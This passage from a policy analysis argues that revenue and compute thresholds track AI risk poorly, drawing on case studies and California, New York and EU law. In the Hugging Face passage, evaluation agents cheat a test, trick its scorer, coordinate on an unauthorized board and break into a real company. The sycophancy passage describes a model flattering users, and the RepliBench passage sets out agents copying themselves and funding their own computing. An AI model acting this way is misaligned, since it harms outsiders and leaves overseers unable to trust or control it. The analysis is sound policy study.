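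Ratings and usage don't measure what happens to someone after the conversation. An angry man who asks whether to quit his job may give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages him, then regret quitting a month later. Averages can also hide harm to vulnerable users. If one user in 1,000 is in a mental health crisis, the overall approval rate would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point even if all of these users switched from approval to disapproval. Some of them might well approve of an answer that made their condition worse. OpenAI said that deeply personal advice had not been one of its main concerns, and that it had learned how many people now used ChatGPT for it.

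OpenAI monitored the update for two days, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

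The quick withdrawal is some evidence that markets reward safety. Approval from a small group of users misled OpenAI before the launch, but feedback from a much larger group later helped persuade it to withdraw the flattering version. Approval isn't the same as profit, and OpenAI gave no figures on whether that version would have earned more. But user tests are some of the earliest evidence a company has about whether a product will sell, and users in these tests preferred the more harmful version.

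### Nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or pornographic image. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 websites that offered this in March 2026, which together had about 40 million visitors a month. Most let new users make a few images for free, then typically charge 10 to 50 cents for each additional one.

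The customers get the pictures they pay for, and the harm falls on the people shown in them, most of whom are women and girls. An app's owner may earn less than a dollar from a picture that does serious damage. AFP's *AI-powered 'nudify' apps fuel deadly wave of digital blackmail* (2025) cites a survey in which 6% of American teenagers had been direct victims of deepfake nudes. It also reports that a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide after blackmailers demanded $3,000 to suppress an apparently AI-generated nude picture of him.

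Estimates of the nudifier industry's revenue vary widely. Lakatos reviewed 85 websites for the publication Indicator in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and produced what he believes was the first estimate of their revenue. The Tech Transparency Project, a research group, looked instead at apps in Apple's and Google's stores in *Broken Promises* and later *Dangerous by Design*, both of which use revenue data from the analytics firm AppMagic.

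| Sites or apps | Period | Estimated revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 websites | Six months to May 2025 | $2.6 million to $18.4 million | AFP, from Indicator |
| 85 websites | One year | Up to $36 million | AFP, from Indicator |
| 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's | Since each app's launch | $117 million | Tech Transparency Project, first report |
| Apps found by searching both stores | Since each app's launch | Over $122 million | Tech Transparency Project, second report |

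The app figures probably overstate the revenue from nudification, because they include all of an app's revenue, and many of these apps also make ordinary videos or swap faces. The website figures probably leave out a lot of revenue. Many nudification services run inside Telegram. The operators of one website also claim to have paid more than $2.6 million in commission to people who sent them customers. The commission is at most 40% of what those customers spend, so if the claim is true, they spent at least $6.5 million.

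Even $36 million a year is only about 0.3% of OpenAI's $13 billion in 2025 revenue. Anyone who ranked AI businesses by revenue would overlook this one, although it reaches tens of millions of people and its victims include schoolchildren.

Apple and Google take a share of what apps in their stores earn. Both companies' rules prohibit this kind of content, but when the Tech Transparency Project searched the stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", about 40% of the apps it found could show women nude or scantily clad. Both stores also ran advertisements for some of these apps. Bad publicity led these two very large companies to act, but only after outsiders had repeatedly checked their stores. Each company removed more than two dozen apps after the first report, and after the second Apple removed another 15 and Google another seven. By June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue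 could no longer find such apps with the search terms that had worked in March.

Around the start of 2026, many users of the social network X publicly asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. After a backlash, xAI restricted access to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing people on 14 January. The charge probably reduced the number of such pictures, but paying customers could still make them during those five days.

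Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the European Union to sell, deploy or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material are illegal too. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it applies regardless of how much a product earns. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers must have adequate technical safeguards against making such material before they put a system on the market. A general image generator without those safeguards could therefore be banned too.

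Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a single company is roughly as large as the highest estimate of what all 85 websites earn in a year. But it is hard to find someone to fine. The owners of 144 of the 181 websites hid their names in the domain records, and one of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law. Like Shavell's judgment-proof firms, owners whom no court can reach have little reason to take care, however large the fine.

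NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began. One day is much too soon to judge a law that national authorities have to enforce, and those authorities may do better by pressuring suppliers. The internet company Cloudflare helps deliver 104 of the 181 websites, though the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found no sign that Cloudflare knows what the sites do. Benton (2026), in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, reports that the European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms.

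### Songs that bots listen to

Nudification apps have real customers, but fraudsters on music streaming services can make money from songs that nobody wants to hear. Many services put part of their income into a pool and divide it by each song's share of plays. If the pool is $10 million and a fraudster's bots account for 1% of all plays, the fraudster collects $100,000 that would otherwise have gone to musicians. Listeners pay the same subscription, so the service's revenue doesn't change. AI helps by generating enough songs to spread the bots' plays across, so that no single song has suspiciously many.

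The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated songs a day. These songs make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of plays. In 2025, up to 85% of their plays were fraudulent. If the 1–3% and 85% figures held at the same time, fake plays of AI music would make up at most about 2.6% of all plays on Deezer.

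These figures come only from Deezer, which labels AI songs and keeps them out of its recommendations. That partly explains why so few people play them, and other services may do more or less to discourage AI music. Still, someone who looked only at uploads would think AI music was about to take over, and someone who looked at royalties before anyone removed the fake plays would think people liked it, when most of the apparent listeners were bots.

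### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software when some of them broke into Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

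The agents don't seem to have been trying to make money. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that they found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. As in the boat-race case, the agents were pursuing a score, but this time they damaged a real company that had no part in the test.

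The agents were in an evaluation and had no customers, so OpenAI's sales that week would not have shown any sign of the attack. The company may still end up paying some of the cost. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It filed the suit on 16 November, four months after the break-in, and a court may take years to decide what OpenAI owes, if anything.

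In OpenAI's defence, companies run such evaluations partly to find dangerous abilities before they sell a model. A developer that skipped them would save money and avoid this kind of accident, but its customers might then discover the same abilities.

### Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview widely

A dangerous model that many customers would pay for can also earn little because its developer decides not to sell it to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would restrict Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything comparable.

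Judged by general sales, Mythos Preview was a failure, but Anthropic restricted access to it because it was so capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was better at finding flaws in practice. A sceptic could therefore reasonably think that Anthropic had exaggerated part of the danger, especially since describing a model as too powerful to sell is good publicity.

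Anthropic gave up perhaps two months of general sales of its best model. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Nobody outside the company knows what the lost sales would have been worth. Its decision to forgo them is evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes accept a loss for the sake of safety. The decision may also have been good business in the long run, because a major attack carried out with the model could have cost Anthropic far more than two months' revenue. But Anthropic's revenue during those months was lower because it had recognized a danger, so a safety score based on revenue would have been lower because the company was careful.

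### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer usually earns nothing from this. Hospitals can use such a model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study it closely. People can also remove its safeguards, and no provider can detect this or cut off their access.

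Much of the nudification industry depends on models of this kind. The websites typically build on general-purpose image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. Users also adapt these models to reproduce a particular person's face or body from a handful of photographs. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites research that found nearly 35,000 publicly available models adapted to depict real people since late 2022.

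Some of this misuse makes money for website owners, but much of it apparently earns nobody anything. Posts on X contained 5,745 direct links to commercial nudification websites. On the message board 4chan, people who asked for such pictures were more likely to end up with guides and free software, and those who made them for others were often content with admiration. The Institute counted links and posts, not pictures, so its figures can't show whether free or paid tools do more harm, but they suggest that the harm would continue even if every commercial website closed.

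OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a mistake is much harder to correct. A free model earns nothing from downloads whether it helps doctors, helps people humiliate their classmates, or does both, so profit doesn't show how much good or harm it does.

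### Earning money as a warning sign

Petersson's concern that a dangerous AI might first acquire money also appears in government testing. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself and keep the copies running without human help. The tests cover an agent's ability to obtain its own weights, install them on other computers, keep them running there and acquire the resources to pay for this. The leading models of the time could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled with the identity checks that many financial services require.

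An AI agent that earns more than its computing power costs can spend the surplus on running more copies of itself. Suppose a computer that can run one copy costs $10,000 a month, and a copy working online earns $15,000 a month. The $5,000 surplus pays for half of another copy, so the number of copies can grow by 50% a month, and one copy could become about 130 after a year (1.5^12). A copy that earned only $9,000 a month would run out of money and stop. In practice, the copies would run out of customers, or somebody would notice and shut their accounts, long before such growth had lasted many years.

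The agent spreads only if it earns more than it costs to run, which is also what makes a token profitable. An investor would welcome that profit from a product under its owner's control, but a safety tester would be alarmed to see an agent earn it without an owner. Current agents may still be some way from doing so, since every business in Andon Labs' three-day trial lost money. The attack on Hugging Face by agents suggests that they could also acquire resources without earning money, since an agent that can break into other people's computers may not need to pay for its own.

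## How laws and safety frameworks use revenue

California and New York regulate AI developers without defining AGI. They use the amount of computing behind a model and the developer's annual revenue to decide which developers to regulate. Developers with revenue above $500 million have extra duties, but neither state treats high revenue as a sign that a model is safe.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later training such as reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar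 year.

All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not mislead people about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report them. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a frontier model. They must also report to the state, normally every three months, on the dangers of models they use internally.

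Only large developers face SB 53's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue. A smaller frontier developer that hides an accident also breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

The legislature used revenue to identify companies that can afford to comply. It wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it told the state's Department of Technology to check every year whether the "large" category still describes well-resourced developers. Revenue suits that purpose better than profit. OpenAI is still losing money, so a profit test could exempt one of the largest developers in the world.

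Revenue is also a late signal. A laboratory that launched its first product in January 2027 and took in $5 billion by December would not count as large until 2028. A more serious gap is that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks. The legislature acknowledged this in the law itself and wrote that California may then need more legislation.

SB 53 does little about the scams that worry Schwartz. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A gang that takes $5,000 from each victim would need 200,000 victims to reach $1 billion, and those scams would still not be a single incident.

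### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by their spending. According to JD Supra, they had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Accredited universities doing academic research were exempt. The act also covered some smaller models that developers had trained on the output of larger ones, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

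Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. A laboratory that had spent $200 million on training a frontier model but sold nothing would have been a large developer under the first version but isn't one under the amended version, although its model is just as dangerous.

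The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its computing threshold is the same 10^26 operations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. As in California, the duties include publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act does not cover companies that only build products on other developers' models, however much they earn.

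### The EU AI Act

The European Union doesn't use revenue to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could do widespread harm. The act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The European Commission can also designate a model below that level. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria it should consider, including test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of registered users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. If 12,000 firms rented a model for €50 a month, its developer would earn €7.2 million a year, far too little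 to count as a large developer in California, but the model would meet the EU's user threshold, as would a free model with the same users. Reach is only one of the criteria, so meeting the threshold doesn't settle whether the Commission will designate the model.

The number of people who rely on a model is a better guide than its revenue to how far a fault could spread, because the same mistake can affect all of them. But that number is no guide to the risks of a model that a laboratory hasn't released.

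Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and test the models by trying to make them misbehave. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and misuse (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025).

### Federal proposals

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

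Such approval would be a clearance test, presumably based on evaluations of the model rather than on the developer's financial accounts. Existing American laws require much less. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan and following it.

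An early version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had requirements that varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, set revenue thresholds. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a company that had trained a frontier model would be a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, and a large frontier developer if it exceeded $500 million. A laboratory with no sales or wealthy affiliates would have been exempt from even the basic duties, whatever model it had trained.

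That draft had much heavier penalties than the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts them at up to $1 million a day, so a year-long violation could cost up to $365 million.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of some specific dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. AI companies use these thresholds in their safety frameworks, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they set and assess them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a company might test for such an ability. Novices attempt the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the company measures how much the model improves their success rate.

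Testing how much a model helps novices carry out a simulated attack measures the danger more directly than revenue or computing does, but the result depends on the quality of the test. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of another 100 succeed with it. The measured gain is 15 percentage points, which is below the threshold if the company has set it at 20. But with groups of this size, the margin of error is about ten points, so the true gain could still be above 20. The simulation may also be easier or harder than a real attack.

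Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". The tests have to improve as the models do, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A law that depends on such tests can also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one may bring expensive duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and add that dangerous tendencies are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to identify. A law could reduce the problem by requiring every developer above a certain size to run the tests, but it would then need another measure to determine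 which developers are that large.

### Compute thresholds

The other trigger is usually training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why it appealed to regulators. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up training. This took huge quantities of chips and energy, which outsiders could track, and researchers could roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it. A developer can also estimate the number of operations before training begins, so it knows in advance which rules will apply.

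Recent models have weakened the link between compute and ability. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set performance records. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms.

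According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with the total that California counts. One reader replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above California's threshold. Even so, SB 53 requires a public report only for models above that threshold, so Anthropic could legally release a very capable Claude model without one if training took 9 × 10^25 operations.

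Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also thinks that 10^26 FLOPs of training compute is too high a threshold to be the only test. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes his view that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because they relied on this threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, although McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes its training is more efficient.

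A lower threshold would help for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A dangerous model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028 and less than 4 × 10^24 by 2030, below even the EU's threshold. If legislators kept lowering the threshold to catch such models, they would also catch more and more harmless ones.

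Developers and regulators can also disagree about what counts as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. They also cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models do better when they have more time to reason about a question, and training compute doesn't include that time.

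Limiting one part of training could also push developers towards another. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to an OpenAI proposal that laboratories base voluntary limits partly on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored nearly the same on that measure, but Radar Digital reports scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which a limit on initial training alone would not restrict.

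### Regulating companies by their spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI companies as a whole, instead of individual models. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in daily management can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a drugmaker's actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But an AI company can create danger without releasing a new model, for example by letting a spy steal its training methods or by putting a flawed model in charge of the company's security.

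Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. A spending test covers laboratories that have no customers, including a developer that keeps its best model for itself and uses it to trade on financial markets. Counting planned spending avoids the delay in California's revenue test. The companies at the frontier change less often than their models do, so legislators would not have to revise the figure as often as a threshold based on models.

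The sample law keeps some of the vagueness of AGI because it counts spending on research aimed at models whose adaptability or reasoning matches "typical human cognition". This test is still easier to apply than an AGI milestone, since it depends on what the developer is trying to build and not on whether it has succeeded. Companies could also try to divide their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one.

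A more serious weakness is that a company far behind the frontier may still have a dangerous model. If many small developers could make models that help with biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would miss them all. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed to governments in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. Covered developers would have to engage independent evaluators and publish a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may be needed later if dangerous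 models become cheaper to train.

### Four developers compared

The four developers below are invented to show how the triggers differ.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Operations in largest training run | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable chatbot firm | $2 billion | $600 million | 2 × 10^26 | No severe danger found |
| Laboratory without sales | None | $1.2 billion | 6 × 10^25 | Model can break into well-defended networks |
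| Seller of fraud tools | $5 million | None | None, because it rents a model | Customers cheat people out of their savings |
| Open-weight developer | None | $100 million | 2 × 10^25 | Model can help make a pathogen |

The next table shows which of them each trigger would catch, assuming that the capability tests work.

| Trigger | Chatbot firm | Laboratory | Fraud seller | Open-weight developer |
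|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability in hacking or biology | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training compute above 10^26 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training compute above 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Research spending above $1 billion | No | Yes | No | No |
| California's test for a large developer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's proposed test | Yes | Yes | No | No |

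Of the four, only the chatbot firm would face California's full duties, yet it is the one that poses no known severe danger. A firm with millions of users deserves some scrutiny, but this result shows that revenue is a poor guide to risk. If the laboratory had used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its model, it would have had to report serious accidents but not publish a safety plan. It also would not have had to write a public report as long as it kept the model to itself.

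Neither the revenue test nor the spending test covers the open-weight developer. California's revenue test would cover a technology giant that gave away the same model if it had also trained a frontier model, because the state counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue from advertising or phones. A trigger based on ability can cover the small developer too, but only if somebody evaluates the model before its release, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

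No trigger covers the fraud seller, because it trains no model, earns little, and needs only the ability to write convincing messages, which honest businesses also use. Laws on how people use AI fit this case better. Fraud is already a crime whatever tools the criminal uses, and the EU's ban on nudification systems applies regardless of revenue.

### Who holds power, who uses AI and who pays

Schwartz argues in TechRadar that intelligence is too complex to be the only trigger for concern and that "power might be a better lens". He asks who uses AI, how they use it and who has to repair the damage when it fails, and he wants regulators to press companies on liability, identity checks and ownership.

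Some aspects of power are measurable. Company records show who owns a laboratory, and regulators could ask how much computing it controls. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a laboratory's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing between different uses. Unlike revenue or a model's test scores, these figures would show how much a company lets AI do. The company would produce them itself, so outsiders would need access to check them, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators that access. But power has no common unit, so nobody can say whether an AI system that runs a power station has more of it than one that writes half of a laboratory's code.

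Counting users is easier than finding out what they are doing. The EU already considers the number of registered users, and a provider could check customers' identities before giving them access to its most dangerous tools. These checks would miss criminals with stolen API keys and people who run open-weight models on their own computers, and stricter checks would make ordinary users give up some privacy.

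The question of who pays can be written as a ratio:

share of harm covered = (assets + insurance) ÷ cost of a plausible disaster

The uninsured firm in the earlier example could pay $1 billion of the disaster's $20 billion cost, or 5%. Auditors can check a firm's assets and insurers can confirm its coverage, but the cost of a disaster that has never happened is a guess. A regulator could avoid guessing by setting a fixed amount, such as the $1 billion in damage that California uses as a threshold for catastrophic risk. A developer with $200 million in assets and insurance combined could then cover 20% of that amount.

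SB 53 doesn't require developers to show that they could pay for any damage their models cause. A law that did could make a laboratory with no sales, if it had already spent its investors' money, buy insurance or find a richer backer before releasing its model. Such a law could also stop a university from releasing a harmless model.
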